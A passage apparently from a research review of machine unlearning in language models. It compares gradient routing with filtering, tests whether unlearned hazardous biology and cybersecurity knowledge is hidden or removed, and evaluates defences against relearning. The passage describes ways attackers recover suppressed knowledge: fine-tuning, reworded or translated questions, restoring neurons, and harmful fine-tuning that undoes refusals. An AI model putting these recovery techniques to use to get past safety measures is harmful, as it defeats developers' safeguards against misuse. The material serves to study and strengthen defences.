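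Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material. On Spanish text without masking, the gradients were much larger relative to the size of the weights in the removable part of the network than elsewhere. They also estimated how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though these are all very small models.

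### Comparisons with filtering and with unlearning afterwards

Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where the unwanted stories mentioned forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering out the labelled ones, and the removal lasted better under retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, filtering was the most durable method.

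The same approach was less selective in a model with 700 million weights, in which they routed only 20 words related to virology. Deleting the removable part raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94. After a little repair training and retraining on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 and 0.03. The lasting effect was therefore mostly on virology, but much smaller than the initial one.

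Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test, training a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then removing its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5 or 6% more computation than a model trained on unfiltered data to reach the same general performance.

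They then trained each model on biology again until its loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The reported sevenfold resistance to retraining is the ratio of 92 million to 13 million tokens. This resistance is about as strong as that of a model never trained on the material. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so recovery took about two thirds as much text as the original training. The masked model's small advantage over the weaker filter seems to come partly from its slightly worse general performance, since the advantage largely disappeared when Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general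 ability.

### One model with several removable parts

Filtering yields one model for each choice of what to leave out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method intended to serve users with different permissions from one training run. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every feed-forward layer for each category of sensitive knowledge.

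- On text from a sensitive category, the model predicts with the shared weights and that category's module. The module always learns from the text, and the shared weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main test).
- On general text, the shared weights always learn. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

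Four modules allow 16 combinations, since each can be on or off. If the shared weights learn from sensitive text more often, the model performs better on the retained categories, but the removal is weaker.

Roland and colleagues report a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to reach the same loss. The table gives this ratio for models of about 26 million weights, trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable categories.

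| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, but retraining almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt, which raises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set. The removed topics still score 0.77 because a model can learn most of what it needs for such stories from other stories.

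The pattern was similar with 800 million weights and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Producing the five versions tested took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. Adapters trained separately for each category on top of a filtered model did about as well as GRAM here, but their performance fell when several were switched on together.

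The largest difference appeared when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels. Filtering and adapters then treated unlabelled sensitive text as general text and ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed categories. GRAM reached 0.60, but its ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lower ratio on the removed categories to absorption but haven't tested this directly. The labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of document.

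Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and its performance on the removed categories fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. At every size, the simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens to retrain with.

### What must be decided in advance

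Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Some sensitive knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary science for any method to separate the two.

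Routing requires the developer to choose the categories, label at least some of the data and reserve the removable weights before training starts, so it can't be applied to a finished model. It also can't handle a later request to delete one person's data, because that person's record has already changed the shared weights and none of the modules corresponds to that person.

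## Testing whether the influence is gone

Developers who did not reserve removable weights before training have to unlearn from a finished model. If the model then scores low on the targeted knowledge, the method may have removed that knowledge from the weights or only stopped the model from using it. Audits of the Harry Potter model suggested that it retained much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Researchers have since designed tests to distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge.

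### A definition of removal

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal of a fact by whether the weights still depend on it. Their example compares our world, where the World Health Organization began in 1948, with a hypothetical one where it began in 1949. Developers in both worlds train a model and unlearn the founding year in exactly the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model comes from, because the models differ only through the randomness of training.

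In symbols, the condition is

$$I\bigl(U(\theta),\,Y\bigr) = 0$$

where Y is the correct answer, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure and I the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A question with two equally likely answers holds one bit. If someone could use the weights to answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, the weights would reveal at least 0.53 bits per question.

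The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. A model retrained without those facts meets it automatically. An (ε, δ) certificate would also limit how much the weights can reveal, even after further training. Large language models have no such certificate, so researchers have to test for any remaining information experimentally.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

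In a relearning test, a tester briefly trains an unlearned model on the removed material and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. But a model that had lost the knowledge would also learn it from this training, so the tester needs to compare the two speeds. Lynch and colleagues had no such comparison when they fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on sentences from the books.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts that the developer tried to remove into two groups, then training the unlearned model on one group and testing it only on the other. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. The training can't teach the model the test facts, so if accuracy on them rises well above guessing, the answers must already have been in the weights. Training on one group can bring out the facts in the other because unlearning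 acted on both in the same way, so reversing the suppression for one tends to reverse it for the other.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using four collections of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century,
- MMLU questions, sorted into categories with little in common,
- WMDP questions, without those that shared information,
- randomly generated birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

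Each test group had 157 questions, and the training group had four times as many. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the later training and the test used multiple-choice questions, so blocking one format wasn't enough to pass. Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and ordinary training on all the wrong answers to each question. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%.

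Their measure, calculated on the test group, is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the extra training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

For the three collections that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned model would score at least 70%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% rather than zero. Even against that baseline, 88% is far closer to full knowledge than to none.

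Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retained questions had dropped to 25%, but the extra training still restored most of the knowledge of the dates. Accuracy also often recovered when they left out the retain term, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why the facts survived.

On the invented birth years, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger gave the same extra training to a model that had never seen the birth years, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, so a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tried only one collection of fine-tuned facts. TOFU also uses facts from a fine-tuning run, so a method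 that does well on TOFU may do much worse on knowledge from a model's original training.

### What the split can miss

Training on some of the unlearned facts and checking whether the others return can prove that a method hid facts, but not that it removed them. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, training on some might leave the others suppressed, and those facts would seem to be gone while still in the weights.

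Deeb and Roger checked their test on a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught it invented birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then ran gradient difference on the second half only, with other people's birth years as the retain set, which pushed the model to hide the facts person by person. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set, against 82% on the retain set. After the test's extra training, accuracy on the forget set rose back to 83%. The test therefore worked even when the hiding was quite specific, but Deeb and Roger are unsure how far this result carries over to models that hide knowledge in less artificial ways.

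The design also requires facts that are independent of each other. A skill such as programming doesn't divide into separate facts, so the test can't show whether a model has lost it.

Researchers have since used the design to compare new methods. In 2025, for example, Sondej and Yang used it to show that CIR's effect is more durable than that of older methods.

### Strong scores and reworded questions

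Deeb and Roger's test needs access to the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues examined what a user could learn from an unlearned model just by asking it questions. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods to the resulting model.

NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO change the model's weights. AltPO combines an NPO-style penalty on the forgotten answer with a reward for plausible alternatives. SPUL and ICUL leave the weights unchanged; SPUL adds a short sequence of learned vectors to the user's prompt, and ICUL adds examples with wrong answers.

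NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three TOFU forget sets. RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The two prompt-based methods, SPUL and ICUL, failed on the 10% set with scores of 0.001 and 0.006, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the next test.

That test used the 40 questions about the two authors in the 1% set. An automated system reworded each question in eight styles and tried again when a reply revealed nothing. Another language model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table shows the results next to the standard scores for the same forget set. The privacy score comes from an attack that tries to recognise training text, and 0 is ideal.

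| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Privacy score | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 29.4 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 4.3 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | −5.4 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | −29.9 | 84.3% |

SimNPO is closest to ideal on forget quality and privacy, but about three quarters of its replies counted as leaks. The rate ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the style of the question.

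Forget quality can miss this because it depends only on the probabilities of prepared answers, not on the text the model generates. It is also weakest on the small 1% set.

### The missing comparison

The leak rates are hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a retrained model, and their examples suggest that this rate would not be close to zero.

One of the main example questions asks where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The SimNPO model correctly answered Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him would probably guess the same from his surname. Another question asks for his gender, which a model can also infer from his name.

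The automatic scorer also counts some wrong answers as leaks. Asked about the same author's parents, the SimNPO model replied that they were an architect and a journalist, but the TOFU profile lists a florist and a game developer. The reply still scored 0.739, perhaps because its wording closely resembles the reference answer. Across all 1,280 replies, the scores correlated at 0.924 with ROUGE-L, which also measures shared wording. A retrained model's plausible wrong guesses could therefore count as leaks too, and repeated attempts would give it several chances to produce one.

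One author checked ten replies by hand without seeing the scores, and the automatic decision was right for seven. Two of the three errors were wrong answers counted as leaks. The third was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate the error rate.

Other replies can't be guesses. The AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award and described it in the exact words of the reference answer. The NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. These models clearly kept some of the facts that their forget quality suggested they had lost, but we can't tell from the study how many.

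Gupta and colleagues also asked the 40 questions in seven other languages, without trying to get around the unlearning. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks, meaning they had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, and there is no figure for the model before unlearning. The rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese for all four methods. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in another script would share almost no words with them, so the zero rate is weak evidence that the facts could not be recovered in those languages.

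### Looking inside public models

One research group ran the methods in the table itself, on invented authors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined 23 published models that other people had already trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They did the study in Anthropic's fellows programme.

The usual test is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where a model answers multiple-choice questions by picking a letter from A to D. The news site Infobae reports that the unlearned models' accuracy had fallen towards chance while their general ability held up. Shone and Dunlap then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the texts of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

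The two tests can disagree because unlearning may affect the letters and not the answers, as Gu and colleagues had found with ascent-based losses.

The number 14 depends on the cutoff Shone and Dunlap chose. Zephyr-7B, for example, originally answered 44% of the questions correctly, or about 874. A version that still ranked the right answer first on 440 of them would count among the 14, but one that did so on 430 would not.

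### Disrupted computation and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons in each unlearned model with those in the original. A neuron here is a unit in a feed-forward layer that adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the text. They found that unlearning lowers the score in two ways.

In the first, the unlearned model disrupts its own computation. Some neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly than before to text about cybersecurity but still respond weakly to other text. Their output adds noise to the activations, which prevents the later layers from computing the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor triggered by text about the subject. The methods with the best scores on the standard test work this way.

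Two earlier findings about RMU fit this pattern. Huu-Tien and colleagues had also compared it to a backdoor. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* traces much of RMU's effect to heavy noise in the activations. Without this noise, the model again wrote mostly coherent text on hazardous subjects and regained much, but not all, of its original knowledge, so RMU seems to have a deeper effect as well.

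The other pattern is late suppression, which Shone and Dunlap found in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning. These models seem to compute the right answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the output. The changes affect both cybersecurity text and other text. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and in TAR up to several hundred times. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO penalise only the model's final probabilities, so they don't require the model to stop computing the answer.

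Shone and Dunlap checked that the changed neurons were responsible for the lost answers. In some of the models, restoring a small group of these neurons to their original state brought answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

A model can also fail the answer-text test and still contain the answers. 新智元 reports that models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap reversed the shift, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. These results suggest that the 14 models were probably not the only ones that kept their knowledge.

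### What a low score should look like

The study has no retrained models for comparison, which may make the unlearning look worse than it is. The earlier search of the WMDP forget documents suggested that a model trained without them could still know many of the cybersecurity answers, and it would rank those first too. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore be knowledge that the unlearning request did not cover.

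Shone and Dunlap conclude, according to Infobae, that a method that erased the forget documents might not score well on today's tests, because a good score requires the model to fail on everything about the subject. They doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that lies outside the forget documents. They suggest separating hazardous knowledge during training instead, as gradient routing and GRAM do.

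The companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gives a reason why removal after training is hard. It finds that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took between 44 and 273, 新智元 reports. The same neuron can also serve unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, so switching it off to remove the first fact would weaken the second.

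When researchers interfered with the neurons that help the model recall García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A retrained model that had never learned the author might make a similar guess. In most of the 23 unlearned models, by contrast, the right answer usually remained the top-ranked answer.

None of this measures how much a model could help an attacker. Picking the right answer from four short options is much easier than planning a cyberattack, and Shone and Dunlap did not test whether a model could plan one.

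### When hiding may be enough

Many people use a language model only through its provider's website or programming interface. They can't see the weights, so they can't retrain the model or change its neurons. Against these users, a method that hides knowledge well may be enough, even if it doesn't remove it. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post mostly about removing knowledge for good, accepts that suppression may be sufficient, depending on the likely attackers and the severity of the risk. In such cases, an unlearning method that takes little compute would be good enough.

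Deeb and Roger also concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since a model would be safe if no prompt could get it to reveal the knowledge it still held. But they object that nobody can try every prompt. RMU resisted many automated attempts to get around it, but people writing their own prompts succeeded. Removal would also protect against untested prompts.

The test by Gupta and colleagues is the most relevant one for this kind of access because it uses only questions. Even if many of the leaks they counted were guesses, the word-for-word answers show that a model with high forget quality can still reveal the facts to users. A provider can add other defences, such as filters on the model's replies, but their protection doesn't come from unlearning.

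Hidden information also has to stay hidden whatever happens to the model later. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which lets them change its weights to a limited extent. The provider may also train the model further, which can bring back forgotten facts if the new text is related to them. Once a company publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can do everything the tests on the weights do.

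How thorough unlearning must be also depends on its purpose. Hiding information may satisfy a copyright holder, but not a person who wants a company to stop holding their data. Deeb and Roger therefore ask researchers to state whether a new method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access, and to support any claim of removal with attempts to recover the information.

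## Training for resistance to relearning

Further training brings back much of what most unlearning methods suppress. Some newer methods therefore build this later training into the objective, optimising for weights that still suppress the forget set afterwards.

### A flatter forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat unlearning as a game. The developer chooses the weights θ, and an attacker may then add any change δ whose length is at most ρ:

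$$\min_\theta\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Bigr]$$

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model suppresses the forget set, and ℓ_r is the retain loss. The attacker picks the small weight change δ that raises ℓ_f most, so the developer needs weights whose forget loss stays low under any such change.

At a sharp minimum of the forget loss, a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. Suppose the loss depends on one weight and equals ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 if h = 100, but by only 0.005 if h = 1. Both models have the same forget loss on release, yet a short training run could undo the forgetting when h = 100 and hardly affect it when h = 1.

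The attacker's best small move is approximately ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖, which turns the first term into about ℓ_f + ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖. In each training step, the developer makes this move, computes the forget gradient at the new weights, and uses it to update the weights from before the move. This procedure is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and was originally developed to help models generalise to new data.

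Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO, whose loss levels off, and used the combination to make Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology. They then retrained the model on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives one minus the accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Random guessing scores 0.75, and the original model scored about 0.36.

| Relearning run | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 0.57 | 0.70 |
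| 40 examples, 1 pass | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 60 examples, 1 pass | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 20 examples, 3 passes | 0.37 | 0.59 |

General knowledge was about the same with and without SAM (0.42 and 0.44 on MMLU). SAM clearly slowed the recovery, but 60 examples still restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Its radius ρ also needs tuning, since 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) points out that the neighbourhood SAM protects is small on the scale of the weights, so a longer relearning run can leave it.

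In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, NPO with SAM lowered the cybersecurity accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.6% to 27.7%. After retraining with up to 100 passes over 80% of the facts, accuracy on the other 20% was 57.7%.

The choice of unlearning loss may be part of the problem. NPO's gradient shrinks as the answer becomes improbable, so its loss can be nearly flat at weights where the ordinary training loss, which the attacker minimises, is still steep.

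### Plateaus in the attacker's loss

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, flatten the attacker's loss directly. Write L for the ordinary training loss on the unwanted text. Their method, BECON, takes one trial step of length ρ down this loss and penalises the improvement:

$$L(\theta)-L\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}\right)\approx\rho\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert$$

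Examples whose loss changes most in the trial step get more weight. If the penalty works, the loss is high but almost flat around the model's parameters, so the attacker's first steps achieve little.

BECON also tries to raise the *condition number* κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent must keep its steps small enough for the most curved direction, so it can be slow in the flattest one. For a strongly convex loss, each step is guaranteed to shrink the squared distance to the minimum by at least a fraction 1/κ, which is 10% for κ = 10 and 0.1% for κ = 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues added the plateau penalty because training can go faster than this, so a large κ alone doesn't ensure slow relearning.

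When the Zephyr biology test was repeated with NPO, three passes of relearning lowered NPO's score from 0.74 to 0.49, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. With 60 examples, NPO scored 0.37 and NPO with BECON scored 0.64. The comparison does not include SAM. Fan and colleagues' SAM results can't be compared directly with these scores, because plain NPO fell to 0.37 after three passes in their test, so the two attacks were not equally strong.

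Nguyen and colleagues tried stronger attacks on a related task, where Llama-2-7B had to keep refusing harmful requests after an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses for BECON and two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text.

| Passes by the attacker | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
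|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

All three defences ended with similar results. Raising the attacker's learning rate fivefold also increased BECON's harmful response rate from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, as their theory predicts when the attacker takes more and larger steps.

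### Pushing past the margin

Yin and colleagues attribute quick relearning to the point at which unlearning stops. A token's *margin* is its log-probability minus that of the most likely alternative, so the token is no longer the model's top prediction once the margin falls below zero. In their small retrained model, the margin averaged −4.01 on the forgotten answers.

The retain set shares wording with the forget set, so the retain term keeps pushing a forgotten token's probability up while the downward push from a loss such as NPO fades. Training settles where the two balance, and the forget term is often too weak to bring the margin (the right token's logit minus its main competitor's) down to the retrained model's level. If the right token ends with a probability of 0.05 and its main competitor with 0.40, the margin is −2.1, and relearning only has to raise it by 2.1 to restore the answer.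 Starting from −4.0, relearning would have to raise the margin almost twice as far.

Yin and colleagues tested 14 methods on three sizes of Llama model. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin stayed above the retrained model's, and the one exception was a model that had lost its general ability. This happens with NPO and similar losses because their force fades. For RMU and gradient difference, whose force does not fade in this way, they assume that the retain term keeps the margin high.

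Their remedy, *margin calibration*, is a short extra training run. It keeps the original unlearning loss and adds the average over forgotten tokens of

$$\frac1k\log\bigl(1+e^{k(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})}\bigr)$$

where m_θ is the token's current margin, m_ref is its margin in the retrained model, and k = 5. The push on the margin is almost 1 when the margin is 2 above the target, 0.5 at the target, and 0.007 when it is 1 below. It depends on the distance from the target, so it stays strong when the token's probability is already tiny. A KL term on general instructions limits other changes.

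The relearning test retrained the model on 20 of the 400 forgotten questions in TOFU's 10% set and measured ROUGE-L on the other 380. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, calibration lowered the score for all 14 methods, and the average fell from 0.41 to 0.18. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | ROUGE-L after relearning | With calibration | Utility with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
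| NPO with SAM | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Yin and colleagues found that training for resistance sharply reduced average utility, from 0.27 to 0.11, with both values measured using the same software. The seven variants of NPO that other researchers had designed for robustness, including SAM, scored worse after relearning than plain NPO, averaging 0.41 against 0.35 (higher is worse).

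These ROUGE-L scores are weak evidence of recovered knowledge. Retrained models scored 0.40 and 0.43 on TOFU's forgotten questions without any relearning, in earlier tests by Ji and colleagues and in *Stable Forgetting*. The models differ, but much of the 0.41 may come from shared wording, and 0.18 is probably lower than a model that had never seen TOFU's fictitious authors would score. The margins support this reading, since after calibration they averaged 30.8 below the retrained model's, a difference that makes the right token about 20 trillion times less likely relative to its competitor. Only 2 of the 14 calibrated models passed the forget quality test, though none had passed before.

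### Changing the directions that relearning neglects

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that a few directions account for most of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the other directions, called *minor components*.

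The paper derives an approximate formula for the share of the change that comes back along a direction with variance σ² after T relearning steps:

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

Here c is a constant. By the time relearning has undone 99% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 4.5% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights and that the attacker's texts resemble the forget set.

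CIR removes such shared directions from the weight update. *Minor component unlearning* (MCU) applies the same kind of projection to the activations that enter the unlearning loss, so the loss depends only on the remaining components. The paper combined MCU with CIR and the feed-forward loss that Sondej and Yang had found to work best with CIR.

To make the comparison fair, the paper used checkpoints that had forgotten equally well and gave them the same relearning test as NPO with SAM. Random guessing scores 25%.

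| Method | Cybersecurity, before and after relearning | Biology, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| CIR | 23.6%, 38.9% | 23.2%, 29.6% |
| CIR with MCU | 23.9%, 32.6% | 22.8%, 25.4% |

Loss on Wikipedia text was practically the same for all four models. Removing the dominant directions gave more protection than removing an equal number of random ones.

MCU did little without CIR, however. Added to plain RMU, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. SAM, which had failed with NPO, also worked well with CIR. In a comparison without matched checkpoints, SAM gave lower accuracy than MCU on cybersecurity (28.5% against 31.6%) but higher accuracy on biology (31.4% against 26.4%).

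*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's resistance to relearning depends on whether unlearning changed weights that are important to the forget set and unimportant to the retain set. How far the weights move from the original model doesn't by itself predict resistance.

### Maximising the delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the speed of relearning into a number. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its loss still is above the lowest attainable loss L*:

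$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl[L_f(\theta_t)-L^*\bigr]$$

If the excess loss is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 at successive steps, the delay is 3.5. A model with excess losses of 2, 0.2, 0 and 0 starts at the same loss but has a delay of 2.2.

For a convex loss and gradient descent, they prove that the delay is at most the condition number times the excess loss at the start. They try to increase both factors by adding ascent on the forget set and by mixing random weights into the model at every step:

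$$\theta\leftarrow\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{random}}-\eta\nabla L_r+c\,\eta\nabla L_f$$

The method uses random weights because networks tend to have a higher condition number before training than after it. Its update resembles the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, but without the clipping that makes a certificate possible.

On an image classifier that had to forget a random 30% of its training photographs, the version with random weights and no ascent had an average gap of 2.4 percentage points from a retrained model. The gap was 5.0 points for descent on the retain set, 5.4 for SCRUB and 11.5 for SalUn. The random-weight version also took longer to relearn than retain-set descent and SCRUB. SalUn relearned slowly too, but its accuracy on retained photographs was 57%, against 93% for the retrained model. Adding ascent to the random weights brought no further gain.

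The approach failed to delay relearning in Stable Diffusion when Tran and Woo combined it with ESD, an existing method for removing concepts from image generators. Random weights cut the share of nude images from 41% to 22%, but the delay fell from 538 to 524, and to 517 when ascent was added, so the model relearned faster. Tran and Woo suspect the optimiser is the cause, because they relearned with Adam and their theory assumes plain gradient descent.

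### Starting again from the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, distinguished what a model outputs from what its weights contain. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. The second is the model that retraining would produce after a request to forget Korean. They then trained the bilingual model until its predictions almost perfectly matched the English model's.

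The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it. A network with random initial weights, trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In both cases, the original model kept the unwanted ability in its weights even after it was trained to match a retrained model's outputs.

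A developer has no retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary method and then train a fresh network on the suppressed model's predictions. The student acquires the abilities that the teacher still displays. But this takes a whole new training run, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and repairs it by distillation:

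$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights like those of a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the values used in the main comparison, the student keeps 40% of each old weight and adds 6% of the corresponding weight in N. Distillation continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

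A larger α gives more resistance and needs more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. Lee and colleagues count computation in training steps, which leaves out the computation the teacher uses to produce its predictions. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs them for all of it. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their effect over 500 steps of relearning, and UNDO lost less.

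The evidence is weaker for an existing public model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, and distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data. The resulting model relearned the hazardous knowledge in WMDP more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation.

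### When resistance means removal

A model can relearn slowly either because the knowledge is gone or because something hinders the optimiser. Plateaus, high condition numbers and very low margins all hinder the optimiser, and the knowledge may still be in the weights. If it is, a different attack can get past these obstacles. *When Forgotten Facts Return* cites a 2026 sweep in which no earlier method withstood standard fine-tuning when the learning rate was varied. Yin and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can raise the margin, but the limit grows with the number and size of the training steps.

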